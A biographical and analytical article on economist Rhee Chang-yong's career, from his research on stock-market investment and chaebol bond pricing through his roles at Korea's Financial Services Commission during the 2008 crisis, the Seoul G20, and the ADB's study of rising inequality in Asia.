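# Rhee Chang-yong: the career of an economist, from Harvard to the Bank of Korea

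## Education and academic research to 2008

Rhee Chang-yong, born in Nonsan, South Korea, in 1960, is a macroeconomist who was governor of the Bank of Korea from 21 April 2022 to 20 April 2026. The economist Hyun Song Shin succeeded him. In his *Inaugural Address* (2022), Rhee described his career in academia, government and international organisations. He had worked in them in roughly that order. A month before the address, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), then his employer, had listed most of his posts and their dates in *Changyong Rhee to Retire as Director* (2022).

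| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| around 1990 | Assistant professor of economics | University of Rochester, a private research university in New York State |
| 1994–2008 | Professor of economics | Seoul National University, South Korea's leading state university |
| 2008–09 | Vice-chairman | Financial Services Commission (FSC), the government body, created in 2008, that makes financial policy and oversees financial supervision |
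| 2009–11 | Secretary general and sherpa (the official who prepares a summit on behalf of a head of government) | Presidential Committee for the 2010 G20 summit, which organised that year's meeting of leaders of major economies in Seoul |
| 2011–14 | Chief economist | Asian Development Bank (ADB), a Manila-based bank that governments own and that lends for development in Asia and the Pacific |
| 2014–22 | Director, Asia and Pacific Department | IMF, which reviews its members' economies and lends to countries in balance-of-payments trouble |
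| 2022–26 | Governor | Bank of Korea, the central bank, which sets the policy interest rate and aims at 2 percent inflation |

### Studies, university posts and advice to government

Rhee took his first degree in economics at Seoul National University. He graduated with the President's Award for academic achievement, according to the business reporter Seo in *Who is Lee Chang-yong, the leading candidate for Bank of Korea Governor*. He completed his doctorate at Harvard in 1989 under Lawrence Summers, later US Treasury secretary. The IMF's notices and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Rhee Chang Yong* do not give the title of his dissertation, and none of these biographies gives the date of his first degree.

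Rhee was an assistant professor at Rochester by May 1990, when he gave the university as his address on a working paper. From 1994 he taught in Seoul, and he advised the government while teaching there. The World Bank's *Changyong Rhee* says he advised the presidential office, the finance ministry, the central bank, the Korea Development Institute, which is a state think tank, and the country's securities depository. When it hired him, the IMF (2013) also mentioned a seat on the National Economic Advisory Council in the president's office. After the election of December 2007 he joined the economic division of President-elect Lee Myung-bak's transition committee, and a few months later he left the university for the FSC.

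Rhee returned to the difference between advising and deciding when Kearns interviewed him for *The Transformative Central Banker* (2026), near the end of his term as governor. He said he now made the final decision on monetary policy himself, "and that carries a lot of weight."

### Should managers follow the stock market?

Forecasters widely expected business investment to collapse after the stock market crash of October 1987, but it did not. In a working paper of May 1990, *The Stock Market, Profit and Investment*, Blanchard, Rhee and Summers asked why and, more generally, whether managers planning investment should follow share prices even if they believe the prices are wrong. They published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 1993. Olivier Blanchard, then at MIT, later became the IMF's chief economist.

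The argument depends on the q ratio, the market value of firms' capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If a firm's plant would cost 100 to rebuild and investors value it at 120, q is 1.2. In the simplest textbook case, managers and investors have the same information and investors price firms correctly. Investment and q then rise and fall together because both respond to expected profits, and a manager loses nothing by consulting the share price.

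The difficulty arises when the two valuations differ. Investors may know less than managers, or they may be caught in a bubble, paying a high price only because they expect a higher one later. A fad may also keep prices away from underlying value for years because trading against it is too risky.

Barry Bosworth had argued in 1975 that managers should then ignore the market, estimate for themselves the present value of the profits from another unit of capital, and invest until that value equals the unit's cost. Blanchard and colleagues agreed that this would be right if investors only priced existing projects and shareholders never sold. But firms issue new shares and shareholders do sell, so the share price matters to the people managers serve.

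Stanley Fischer and Robert Merton drew the opposite conclusion in 1984. If investors will pay 1.2 for capital that costs 1 to install, the firm should keep selling them shares and installing capital until q falls to 1. The managers themselves would judge the last projects to be poor, but the existing shareholders have still profited from every share sold, and their wealth is at its maximum.

Blanchard and colleagues found this argument incomplete. A firm that can sell overpriced shares does better to put the money into Treasury bills than into machines, since each extra machine lowers the return on capital and each extra bill does not. By this logic, the firm would issue an infinite quantity of shares. It cannot, because trying to exploit the mispricing would end it. Investors read a share issue as a sign of what managers know, and seeing a firm sell stock to buy bills might end the overpricing.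 The profit is also a transfer. When the overpricing is a fad, the profit comes from the new shareholders, to whom the managers will soon have to answer. If the money has gone into poor projects, old and new shareholders together have lost.

So the right course depends on how long managers expect the mispricing to last and how long their shareholders plan to hold their shares. Managers should trust their own judgement if their shareholders are long-term owners, but they have reason to follow Fischer and Merton's advice if those shareholders will sell soon. What managers do in practice could not be determined from theory alone, so Blanchard and colleagues examined historical data.

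They wanted a record long enough to include several booms and crashes, and had to construct the q series themselves for the years before the 1950s. They estimated the market value of US non-financial companies' shares from dividends and dividend yields, added net debt at market value, subtracted assets such as cash and trade credit, and divided by the replacement cost of tangible assets. The annual series runs from 1900 to 1988, with q at 1.26 in 1929, 0.36 in 1932 and 1.28 in 1936. The rebound surprised them. It came partly from a smaller denominator, because firms had invested so little in the Depression that the capital stock shrank from $121 billion to $95 billion.

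Next they split q in two. Write V for the market value of capital, K for its replacement cost and F for fundamentals, the present value of the profits that managers expect from it. Then

q = V/K = (F/K) × (V/F).

F/K is what the capital is worth on its merits, per dollar of cost. V/F, which they called valuation, is the market's over- or underpricing. They then related yearly changes in investment to changes in each part, all in logarithms:

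Δln(I/K) = c + a·Δln(F/K) + b·Δln(V/F).

If managers go by their own view, b is zero. If they follow the market wherever it leads, a and b are equal.

Nobody can observe F, so Blanchard and colleagues first used dividends as a stand-in, because John Lintner's interviews in the 1950s had shown that managers set dividends in line with the earnings they expect to last. A 1 percent rise in dividends relative to capital was associated with a rise of about 0.59 percent in the investment ratio over two years, compared with about 0.30 percent for a 1 percent rise in valuation. Each effect was clearly different from zero, but the gap between them was less certain. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about 15 times in 100, and economists usually require 5 or fewer.

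As a second stand-in for fundamentals, they used the present value of firms' later profits, discounted at 20 percent a year, and kept only the part that could be predicted from information available beforehand. The estimates were 0.55 for fundamentals and 0.37 for valuation, and the gap between them was even weaker than before. They also found that q did not help predict future profits once the equation included current and past profits and dividends, which favoured sceptics of the market.

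Both stand-ins share a flaw. Managers know things about future profits that they have not yet put into the dividend, and investors may know them too. When share prices rise on such news, the rise lands in the measured valuation term although it belongs to fundamentals. Suppose that a share x of the movement in measured valuation is really fundamentals. The measured effect of valuation is then a mixture:

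measured effect = x·a + (1 − x)·b.

Blanchard and colleagues worked through the case in which x is one half. Then 0.30 = 0.5(0.59) + 0.5b, so b is about 0.01, which would mean that managers ignore mispricing altogether. But the result depends heavily on x, which, like F, cannot be observed. If x is one quarter, the same formula gives b of about 0.20. Blanchard and colleagues also suggested that such a correction could make the stronger effect of fundamentals statistically significant as well as large. For any given x, however, the formula multiplies the gap between a and b and its margin of error by the same factor, so the 15 percent figure does not change.

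Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion depends on the reader's prior, "while we wish it were otherwise." A reader who thinks that markets are never wrong will regard the split of q as arbitrary and expect equal effects, which the results do not rule out. A reader who believes in bubbles but thinks that managers follow the market will also keep that view, since the flaw causes no bias if a and b are equal. Only a reader who already suspects that managers ignore bubbles and that dividends miss part of the truth will find strong evidence in the results that managers act independently of the market. The economists said they shared those suspicions.

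For stronger evidence, they looked at two booms that many people at the time suspected were bubbles. If managers ignore a bubble, investment should grow less than q predicts while prices climb, and hold up better than q predicts after prices crash. The late 1980s fit this pattern reasonably well. Investment growth fell short of the prediction by roughly 15 percentage points in 1986 and 14 in 1987, and nearly matched it in 1988, when firms were still largely carrying out decisions made before the crash. Companies were also not exploiting high prices by selling shares. In 1987 they retired 76.5 billion dollars more stock through buybacks and takeovers than they issued. Adjusting for the 1986 tax reform changed little.

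No simple account fits the years around 1929. Investment lagged behind q in the late 1920s, as it should have if managers distrusted the boom. It should have held up in 1931 and 1932 but fell much further than q implied, perhaps because credit had dried up. Firms also sold large amounts of stock at the market's peak, as Fischer and Merton would have advised. Net stock sales in 1929 were 7.5 billion dollars, compared with capital spending of 10.1 billion.

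### The crisis of 1997–98 and the bonds of the chaebol

Rhee's later research with Todd Gormley and Simon Johnson, two economists then at MIT, examined another reason investors may have mispriced firms, which was that they expected the state to bail the firms out. The setting was South Korea's financial crisis. The chaebol, large business groups under common and usually family control, had expanded on cheap credit. In 1996 the five largest (Hyundai, Samsung, LG, Daewoo and SK) had combined sales of 225 trillion won, when the country's yearly output was 449 trillion. Late in 1997 the currency collapsed, and the government turned to the IMF for a loan. The price of a dollar rose from about 800 won before the collapse to an average of 1,400 in 1998.

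Banks stopped lending, and over 1998 firms repaid 15.9 trillion won more to banks and other intermediaries than they borrowed. Yet firms raised 45.9 trillion won, about 9.5 percent of GDP, by selling bonds. Before the crisis most corporate bonds had in effect been bank loans, which banks bought and guaranteed to get around limits on lending to a single firm. Now households moved money from their deposits into bonds through investment trusts. In January 1998 a three-year bond from a highly rated company paid 24 percent, compared with 17 percent for a three-year deposit.

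Gormley, Johnson and Rhee (2006) concluded in *Corporate Bonds* that this new market had served the largest firms as a "spare tire", the US central banker Alan Greenspan's term for a source of finance that keeps an economy moving when its banks fail. Companies in the top five chaebol took 53 percent of net bond finance in 1998, and those in the next twenty-five took 11 percent. The researchers found no sign that the money went to better-run businesses, and they could not explain with their regressions why investors preferred the largest firms.

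The final version, *Ending "Too Big To Fail"* (Gormley, Johnson and Rhee, 2015), used data on the price of each bond to test whether investors had lent to the chaebol because they thought them too big to fail, meaning that the government would rescue any firm whose collapse would damage the whole economy. In its letter to the IMF of 3 December 1997, the government had promised to let bankruptcies run their course and to give no subsidies or tax privileges "to bail out individual corporations", and it repeated the commitment three weeks later. This promise had stronger backing than most of its kind because the IMF and the US Treasury had insisted on it, the incoming president had long opposed the political power of the chaebol, and during 1998 the government let Hanil, the 27th largest group, go bankrupt.

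Gormley and colleagues collected the yields at sale of all 1,175 public bond issues of 1998 and matched 737 of the issues to the accounts of non-financial firms. A lower yield means that investors saw less risk. Average yields were similar for the top five chaebol and independent firms, at 15.1 and 15.7 percent, but interest rates moved too much that year for the raw averages to be a useful comparison. Among firms in the same industry selling bonds of the same maturity in the same month, those in the top five paid about 0.9 percentage points less. They also borrowed about 3.4 times as much as other bond issuers in their industry, adjusted for size and debt.

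Among independent companies, those that went bankrupt between 1999 and 2001 had paid higher bond yields in 1998, so buyers in this young market could tell weak borrowers from sound ones. But among firms in the top five chaebol, those that later defaulted had paid lower yields. Daewoo's companies, which collapsed in 1999, had borrowed more cheaply than those of other chaebol. The evidence for this reversal comes from very few groups, chiefly Daewoo and Hyundai, so it is weaker than the number of bonds might suggest.

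Investors might have had other grounds for favouring the chaebol, and much of the study consists of attempts to find them:

- **Better management.** Gormley and colleagues had no direct measure of firms' prospects in 1998, so they used ownership before the crisis, which earlier research had linked to performance in Korea. In the average top-five firm the controlling family owned about 7 percent of the shares and controlled far more; in independent firms it owned 48 percent. By this measure the most favoured borrowers were among the worst governed.
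- **Sheer size.** The borrowing advantage remained when they compared only the 500 largest firms and when they allowed for size in more flexible ways.
- **Help from sister companies.** The IMF programme banned new debt guarantees within a group, but investors might have counted on informal help. Treating each chaebol as a single borrower left the top five's advantage in bond finance intact. With the whole group's cash flow and debt taken into account, the yield gap was 1.2 points.
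- **Exports and credit ratings.** Neither foreign sales nor foreign-currency debt accounted for the cheaper borrowing, and it persisted between firms with the same rating. The ratings themselves were a poor guide, since chaebol firms that later defaulted had received better ones than those that did not.

Chaebol bonds also did not turn out to be safer. Bonds from the top five chaebol were 8.5 percentage points more likely to default, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The argument that bond buyers expected a rescue therefore rests on ruling out other explanations. Gormley and colleagues could not observe what buyers believed, and they described the evidence as consistent with that expectation.

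The buyers proved to be right. In October 1998 the government, worried about growing debts, capped the amount of bonds that chaebol could issue. Daewoo collapsed the following July, and Hyundai could not roll over its debts in 2000. In both cases officials feared a second crisis and protected the creditors. A publicly funded agency bought Daewoo's bad debts, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank bought Hyundai's bonds. In a separate 2002 paper, Rhee and Gyutaeg Oh estimated that investors in Daewoo recovered 95 percent of their money.

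Economists call a promise like the one made in 1997 time-inconsistent. A government gains by making it, because lenders who believe it will be careful. But once a giant firm is failing, a rescue costs less than a collapse, and lenders who foresee this will not believe the promise. On this account, a firmer pledge would have changed little, because the problem is the size of the firms. The market's reaction to the rescues is consistent with this. From 2001, the top five chaebol sold larger bond issues relative to independent firms than they had before, and their yields fell by a further 0.87 percentage points relative to those of other borrowers, although the fall in yields was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

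## Financial regulator and G20 organiser, 2008 to 2011

Rhee was the first vice-chairman of the Financial Services Commission (FSC), from March 2008 to November 2009. President Lee Myung-bak's new government had just moved financial policy from the finance ministry to the FSC. The ministry kept responsibility for foreign currency policy, and the Bank of Korea continued to set interest rates. Rhee first served under chairman Jun Kwang-woo, a former World Bank economist, who recalled the period in an interview for *Reviving currency swap deal with US is matter of restoring trust* (Yi, 2022).

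The Financial Services Commission (FSC) licensed financial companies and wrote their rules. It reported that in its first six months it approved eight new securities firms and 13 asset managers and reviewed all 1,400 financial regulations, finding about 300 in need of reform. Rhee also chaired the Securities and Futures Commission, according to KED Global's *Korea names IMF official as new central bank head* (2022). That smaller body inside the FSC rules on insider trading, share-price manipulation and company accounts. Because the FSC's members decide jointly, its measures can seldom be credited to a single official.

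### The plan to sell the Korea Development Bank

Rhee's clearest personal commitment at the FSC was to privatising the Korea Development Bank (KDB), the state lender that had bought Hyundai's bonds after the chaebol crisis. In January 2008, Lee Myung-bak's transition committee, on which Rhee sat, had announced a three-stage plan for the sale (The Korea Times, 2008). In June the FSC set out the details in *The Plan for Privatization of KDB and Establishment of KDF* (2008).

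The plan split the bank in two. A holding company would take the bank and Daewoo Securities, a leading broker, and compete abroad as an investment bank. A new Korea Development Fund would receive 49 percent of the holding company's shares, sell them in 2009 and 2010, and use the proceeds to support small and medium-sized firms. The state would sell the other 51 percent by 2012. The fund would lend to private banks, which would choose the borrowers, assess each firm and set the interest rate, and it would cover up to half of each loan against default. The Financial Services Commission argued that Korean banks had grown complacent in a small home market. In 2006 they held only 2.5 percent of their assets abroad, compared with over half at leading global banks.

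Three months later the US investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Finance Minister Kang Man-soo told lawmakers in October that the government might postpone the sale because it could no longer get the price it wanted, Lee (2008) reported in *KDB Privatization Hits Snag on Credit Crisis*. Opposition politicians wanted to scrap the plan because the American banks it imitated had failed or sold themselves to commercial lenders. The prospect of privatisation had also made foreign investors reluctant to buy the KDB's bonds, so the bank was finding it harder to borrow dollars. The National Assembly still passed the necessary laws in March and April 2009, and they took effect that June, according to the Financial Services Commission. The government later withdrew the plan.

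At Rhee's confirmation hearing in 2022, a lawmaker said that Rhee had led the policy of privatising KDB in June 2008 and asked what he thought of it now. Rhee answered that he had "sincerely pushed for the privatization of KDB" and found it regrettable that the bank had gone back to its original state. He called the decision to reverse the policy wrong, although Seo's report of the exchange, *Lee Chang-yong "KDB Privatization Failure, Regrettable and Wrong Decision"*, opens as if he had called the privatisation itself a mistake. He conceded that people considered the privatisation a failure, but attributed this to the cost of the reversal, which happened after he had left office. His quoted answers do not address the October 2008 objection that the state was building an investment bank just as that model was failing.

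### How the crisis reached South Korea

South Korean banks owned few of the American mortgage securities that ruined Lehman. Their weakness was short-term dollar debt, much of which came from the apparently prudent practice of hedging exporters' future income. Suppose a shipyard expects 100 million dollars from a customer in two years and fears that the dollar will fall. It sells those future dollars to a bank at a price fixed today. The bank now carries the risk, so it borrows 100 million dollars, changes them into won, and plans to repay the loan with the shipyard's dollars. Neither can now lose from a change in the exchange rate. But the country's foreign debt has risen by 100 million dollars, and if the loan is short-term, the bank must renew it several times before the customer pays for the ship.

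Branches of foreign banks in Seoul also borrowed heavily in dollars and yen to profit from higher interest rates in South Korea. *南韓因應全球金融危機之經驗及教訓*, 高's study of South Korea's crisis, published in a journal of Taiwan's central bank, found that all three ratios the country's supervisors used to monitor foreign debt had been worsening since 2006.

After Lehman's collapse, lenders stopped renewing the loans. Rhee described the results in *Korea's Integrated Policy Framework Story* (2025), a lecture he gave at the IMF as governor. The foreign branches could not refinance their debts. Some shipping companies cancelled their orders, so shipyards that had already sold the dollars they expected had to buy them in the market, which pushed the dollar up further. The yards had 42 billion dollars in outstanding forward sales, about a fifth of the country's foreign reserves. The won depreciated by 60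 percent in seven months. Even Woori Bank, one of the largest lenders, needed 280 million dollars in government loans when foreign banks insisted on repayment.

On 19 October 2008 the government guaranteed 100 billion dollars of foreign debt and promised another 30 billion for the financial sector. The won and the stock market kept falling, according to *The U.S.-ROK Bilateral Economic Relationship* (2009). The markets turned on 30 October, Seoul time, when the US Federal Reserve announced a currency swap line that let the Bank of Korea temporarily exchange won for up to 30 billion dollars. Within a day the price of a dollar fell by 177 won and share prices rose 12 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily.

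### The Bank Recapitalization Fund

The swap line eased the dollar shortage, but banks also faced losses on loans at home. Capital absorbs such losses, and a bank that runs short of it cuts lending. In November 2008 Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, asked officials in Seoul about the danger. A US Embassy Seoul cable, *Visit of San Francisco Federal Reserve Bank President* (2008), records that Rhee stressed that the banks were safe. Kim Jong-chang, whose Financial Supervisory Service inspected them, said they lacked the capital to cover the bad loans he expected. A month later the FSC announced a Bank Recapitalization Fund of up to 20 trillion won, about 2 percent of GDP.

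*Korea: Bank Recapitalization Fund* (Engbith 2021) describes how the fund worked. The Bank of Korea was to lend 10 trillion won and the KDB 2 trillion. Institutional and private investors would supply the other 8 trillion by buying bonds backed by the securities the fund acquired. The law barred the central bank from lending directly to a body like the fund except in a severe credit contraction, and conditions did not meet that test. The Bank of Korea therefore lent to the KDB, which passed the money on, so the state bank that Rhee wanted to sell was to carry 12 trillion of the fund's 20 trillion won.

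A bank could raise money from the fund by issuing preferred shares, subordinated debt or hybrid securities. Holders of subordinated debt are repaid after other creditors in a bankruptcy, and the hybrid securities were bonds of at least 30 years that counted as core capital. The limit for each bank ranged from 2 trillion won for the largest to 300 billion won for the smallest, and the money could raise a bank's capital ratio by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Officials based these limits on size rather than credit ratings so that using the fund would not make a bank look weak.

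Each applicant promised in writing to lend to smaller firms and help restructure troubled companies, and reported its progress every month. The FSC pledged not to interfere in the banks' management, but it rated them on their promises and used those ratings to set the interest rates they paid. On hybrid securities, a nationwide bank paid 6.59 percent a year if rated "excellent" and 6.89 percent if rated "satisfactory". Regional banks paid 0.3 percentage points more at each rating.

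The fund made only one round of purchases, on 31 March 2009. It bought securities worth 3.96 trillion won, a fifth of its limit, from eight institutions. The amounts below are in billions of won and follow Engbith's figures.

| Institution | Received in March 2009 | Recovered by December 2011 | Recovered by August 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woori Bank | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Kookmin Bank | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
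| NH Bank | 750 | 400 | 350 |
| Hana Bank | 400 | 400 | – |
| Woori Financial Holdings | 300 | 300 | – |
| Kyongnam Bank | 232 | 116 | 116 |
| Kwangju Bank | 174 | 87 | 87 |
| Suhyup Bank | 100 | – | 100 |
| Total | 3,956 | 2,803 | 1,153 |

The state got its money back, but it is harder to judge whether the fund strengthened the banks. The National Assembly's Budget Office concluded in July 2009 that the fund had come late, because most banks had already raised their core capital in 2008. The office also thought that fear of interference had kept Citigroup and SC Cheil Bank away. The FSC replied that the unused money had worked as a backstop, giving investors the confidence to supply capital themselves. The fund's low use is consistent with both accounts, but the timing somewhat favours the Budget Office, since Rhee had told Yellen a month before the announcement that banks were starting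 to issue subordinated debt. Engbith also cites a favourable 2012 assessment that the fund had protected banks against large losses without any "fiscal burden". Rhee was one of its two authors, so he was partly judging his own work.

### Rhee's case to foreign investors

Much of Rhee's work during the crisis was persuading people that fears about the Korean economy were unfounded. In October 2008 he presented *The Korean Financial Market and Economy* (2008) to foreign investors. One slide listed fears of default on foreign debt, a banking crisis and a collapse in housing, and marked each as "fiction". He made the case again in March 2009 in an article for the Asian edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. The FSC republished the article as *FSC Article Published in AWSJ* (2009).

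He mainly argued that commentators were counting debts they should have excluded. Of the 194 billion dollars of foreign debt due in 2009, he wrote, 39 billion was not a real burden, because it consisted of items such as currency hedges and advance payments that shipyards would settle by delivering ships. The remaining 155 billion equalled 77 percent of the country's reserves. Of the 172 billion that banks owed abroad, 72 billion belonged to branches of foreign banks, so it did not affect the solvency of domestic banks. Borrowers were renewing over 91 percent of their foreign debts.

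The rest of the article contrasted 2009 with the crisis of 1997. Companies' debt had fallen from 400 percent of their equity to 104 percent. Banks' average capital ratio had risen from 7.0 to 12.2 percent. Korea had run a current account deficit of 4.2 percent of GDP in 1996, but forecasters now expected a surplus. Rhee doubted that any country had ever become insolvent while running a surplus. Mortgage lenders could lend only 40 to 60 percent of a home's value, compared with 90 to 100 percent in the United States. He also pointed to the new fund for the banks.

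He was right on the main question, since South Korea neither defaulted nor needed an IMF loan. But the debts he subtracted were the ones that had caused the trouble. In the 2025 lecture, Rhee said that regulators had supervised domestic banks strictly but had not paid enough attention to foreign branches, and had not foreseen that hedging could cause serious problems. A foreign branch that loses its funding may not threaten a Korean bank's solvency, but it buys dollars in the same market and weakens the won. South Korea later limited banks' forward positions and put a levy on their foreign borrowing, and applied both rules to foreign branches.

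The article was also too optimistic about the present. Rhee wrote that banks and companies were "experiencing no problems repaying or refinancing their debts." In that same quarter, South Korea's drawings on the Fed's swap line peaked at just over 16 billion dollars, according to *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018). Rhee also took comfort from a current account surplus, but in his 2025 lecture he warned that a shortage of dollars could cause a "surplus bankruptcy" even in a net creditor country. An official trying to stop a run has reason to sound confident, so the article is better evidence of the government's message than of Rhee's private fears.

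### Did Rhee's contacts secure the swap line?

When the president nominated Rhee as governor in 2022, KED Global, the English-language service of the *Korea Economic Daily*, wrote that he had "reportedly contributed" to the swap line. It cited his relationship with Timothy Geithner, whom it wrongly described as Treasury secretary at the time and a fellow Harvard alumnus. In October 2008 Henry Paulson was Treasury secretary and Geithner was president of the New York Fed. Geithner took his degrees at Dartmouth College and Johns Hopkins University. Rhee and Geithner were connected through Summers, who had supervised Rhee's doctorate and was later Geithner's superior at the Treasury.

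The mistake about Geithner's job does not by itself disprove the story, because the New York Fed's president votes on the committee that approved the line. Geithner spoke for the proposal there, arguing that issuing the world's reserve currency "comes with some burdens". But the vote was unanimous, and it covered identical lines for Brazil, Mexico and Singapore. Sheets and colleagues, who had held senior posts at the Fed and the Treasury, report that the staff chose countries that were financially important, had followed sound policies and were likely to benefit from a line. Mexico's central bank governor had pressed for one earlier that month. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, consulted Paulson and the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, who both agreed with the choice of countries.

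In *Why Did the US Federal Reserve Unprecedentedly Offer Swap Lines*, Chey (2012) gives a more political explanation. Chey, who worked at the Bank of Korea during the crisis, recalls that the Fed turned South Korea down until mid-October, partly because the won was not an international currency and other emerging economies would ask for the same. The Fed relented just as President George W. Bush decided to call the first G20 summit. Washington and Europe disagreed about financial reform, and Chey argues that the United States wanted allies among the emerging members. South Korea and Brazil were about to help steer the group as past or future chairs. On 21 October Bush phoned Lee Myung-bak to ask for cooperation, and three days later the Fed asked the Bank of Korea for a formal application.

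The timing suggests that the summit influenced the Fed, but the financial crisis was also spreading quickly in those weeks, which would have changed the Fed's mind anyway. Singapore got a swap line without being in the G20, while Indonesia, a G20 member, asked for one and did not get it. Chey also discusses a study by Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha, who found that the Fed favoured countries where American banks had lent heavily. That fits South Korea, which accounted for 4.2 percent of US banks' foreign claims, better than Brazil or Singapore. The three explanations could all be true for South Korea, and none of them requires a personal friendship.

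Accounts of the Korean side credit other people. According to the Asia Business Daily, Shin Je-yoon, a senior finance ministry official, led the effort. The newspaper also describes Kang's argument that a crisis in emerging economies would spill back into the rich ones, since countries short of dollars would have to sell their US government bonds. Lee (2008) reported in *Korea Seeks Swap Fund With China, Japan* that Robert Rubin and William Rhodes of Citigroup were said to have won over reluctant Fed officials. The FSC mentioned in *FSC's Published Response to the Financial Times Articles* (2008) that Kang had met Rubin that month.

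This division of labour matches the institutions' powers, since the ministry handled foreign currency and the swap was a contract between central banks. Rhee may have made a helpful call, but the claim rests on an unsourced sentence with two errors. His own explanation left no role for personal influence. In July 2022 he told reporters that the United States made the 2008 agreement because it was "beneficial for the U.S.", as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Is Korea-US Currency Swap Possible*.

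### The Seoul G20 summit

Rhee left the FSC in November 2009 to help prepare the G20 summit that South Korea would host a year later. SaKong Il, a former finance minister, chaired the presidential committee in charge. Seo describes Rhee, the committee's secretary general, as head of its planning and coordination team. As the president's sherpa, Rhee also had to negotiate the agenda and the declaration's wording with his counterparts before the leaders arrived.

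The leaders met on 11 and 12 November 2010, at the first G20 summit hosted by a country outside the G8. South Korea had added two subjects to the agenda. One was a global financial safety net, a set of arrangements to supply foreign currency quickly to sound economies caught in a crisis that began elsewhere. South Korea's own experience in 2008 was the obvious argument for it. In September 2010 the committee and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, held a conference in Seoul on reform from an emerging-market perspective. Kim (2010), of the Bank of Korea, presented *Korea's Experience of Crisis and Recovery* there, comparing the crises of 1997 and 2008. The other subject was development. The hosts wanted the G20 to pay more attention to growth and infrastructure in poor countries.

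The leaders adopted the Seoul Development Consensus for Shared Growth. They welcomed new IMF credit lines for countries with sound policies but created no permanent network of swap lines, and Chey judged just over a year later that progress on the safety net had been very limited. They also endorsed the stricter bank capital rules known as Basel III and a shift of more than 6 percent of IMF quota shares, which largely determine votes, towards emerging and under-represented economies. Geithner, as US Treasury secretary, had proposed numerical limits on trade imbalances, but the leaders promised only to draw up guidelines.

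Rhee's part in these results is hard to isolate. Finance ministers and central bankers had negotiated the IMF reform and the bank rules in separate meetings. The development programme and the final declaration went through the sherpas, so his influence was probably greatest on those two. Seo credits him only with contributing to a successful summit, which does not connect him to any particular decision.

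## Asian Development Bank and IMF, 2011 to 2022

In March 2011, four months after the Seoul summit, Rhee moved to Manila as chief economist of the ADB. The chief economist is the bank's main spokesperson on economic trends and runs its Economics and Research Department, according to the ADB's biography of Rhee. The department publishes the *Asian Development Outlook*, a yearly volume that combines forecasts with a long chapter on one theme. A month into the job, Rhee told an audience in New York that Asia's recovery from the global crisis was "quite firm". He added that its high growth rates "will be very hard to continue" in the long term, the Asia Society reported in *Bank Chief* (2011).

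### Rising inequality in Asia

The theme for 2012 was inequality. The share of people in developing Asia living on $1.25 a day or less had fallen from 53 percent in 1990 to 21 percent in 2010. But inequality had risen in 11 of the 28 countries with comparable data. Those 11 countries, which included China, India and Indonesia, held 82 percent of the region's population.

Juzhong Zhuang of the ADB and Ravi Kanbur, an outside adviser from Cornell University, wrote the chapter, *Confronting rising inequality in Asia* (2012), with seven of the bank's economists. They said only that Rhee had "provided guidance at various stages". Rhee co-wrote a shorter paper presenting the argument, *Rising Inequality in Asia and Policy Implications* (Zhuang, Kanbur and Rhee, 2014). The three also edited the background studies as a book, *Inequality in Asia and the Pacific* (2014).

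Their main measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Rank n people from poorest to richest, and write xᵢ for the spending of the person at rank i and μ for average spending. The coefficient is then

G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n²μ).

Suppose five people spend 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 dollars a day. The average is 4, so the Gini coefficient is G = (−4 − 4 + 0 + 8 + 40) / (25 × 4) = 0.40. Zhuang and colleagues multiplied the coefficient by 100 and treated 40 as the threshold for high inequality. For most Asian countries they measured household spending, which is more evenly spread than income. In Vietnam in 2008 the Gini was 37 for spending and 46 for income. Latin American figures use income, so a direct comparison makes Asia look more equal than it is.

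They also estimated how many people rising inequality had kept in poverty. For each country, they combined the final year's average spending with the first year's distribution and counted the people who would still have been below $1.25 a day.

| Country | Gini in first year | Gini in final year | Actual poverty rate | Poverty rate with inequality unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32.4 (1990) | 43.4 (2008) | 13.1% | 4.9% |
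| India | 32.5 (1993) | 37.0 (2010) | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Indonesia | 29.2 (1990) | 38.9 (2011) | 16.3% | 6.1% |

Across all the countries where inequality rose, the difference was 240 million people. This calculation assumes that the economies would have grown just as fast if inequality had not risen, although the economists also believed that the forces behind growth had caused the inequality. They could defend the assumption with evidence that inequality itself harms growth. Andrew Berg and Jonathan Ostry of the IMF had found that periods of growth last longer in more equal countries.

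The study attributed rising inequality to new technology, globalisation and market-oriented reform. New technology can raise the pay of educated workers relative to others. It can also raise the return on capital, which belongs mostly to the rich, relative to wages. Trade and investment tend to go first to cities and coasts, which already have ports and roads. In China, differences in education accounted for 8.1 percent of income inequality in 1995 and 26.5 percent in 2007. Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, labour's share of manufacturing output fell from 48 to 42 percent in China and from 37 to 22 percent in India. Differences between regions, and between town and countryside, accounted for a quarter to a half of all inequality in some countries.

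These figures are better evidence of where the gaps opened than of why. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of the three causes. They plotted changes in the Gini against economic growth for 27 countries and called the relationship statistically significant, as did Zhuang, Kanbur and Rhee. But growth accounted for only 4.7 percent of the variation. In an ordinary regression on 27 countries, that gives a t-statistic of √(0.047 × 25 / 0.953), or about 1.1, well below the value of about 2 usually required for significance.

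Latin America is another difficulty for the argument, because inequality was falling there despite access to the same technology and world markets. South Korea and Taiwan had also combined fast growth with low inequality in the 1960s and 1970s. The study argued that unequal access to schools, jobs and credit magnifies the effect of the three forces, so the result depends partly on policy. This is plausible, but it makes the three forces a less complete explanation.

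Because the economists saw these forces as the engines of growth, they advised governments not to block them. Their remedies were meant to help more people benefit:

- Governments should spend more on health and education, especially for poor households, and replace general subsidies, such as those on fuel, with payments to people in need. A broader tax base would help to pay for this.
- Poorer regions needed better transport and larger transfers from the central budget, and their residents should be free to move elsewhere for work.
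- To create jobs, governments should support small firms and remove policies that make capital artificially cheap compared with labour. Public employment schemes could help temporarily.

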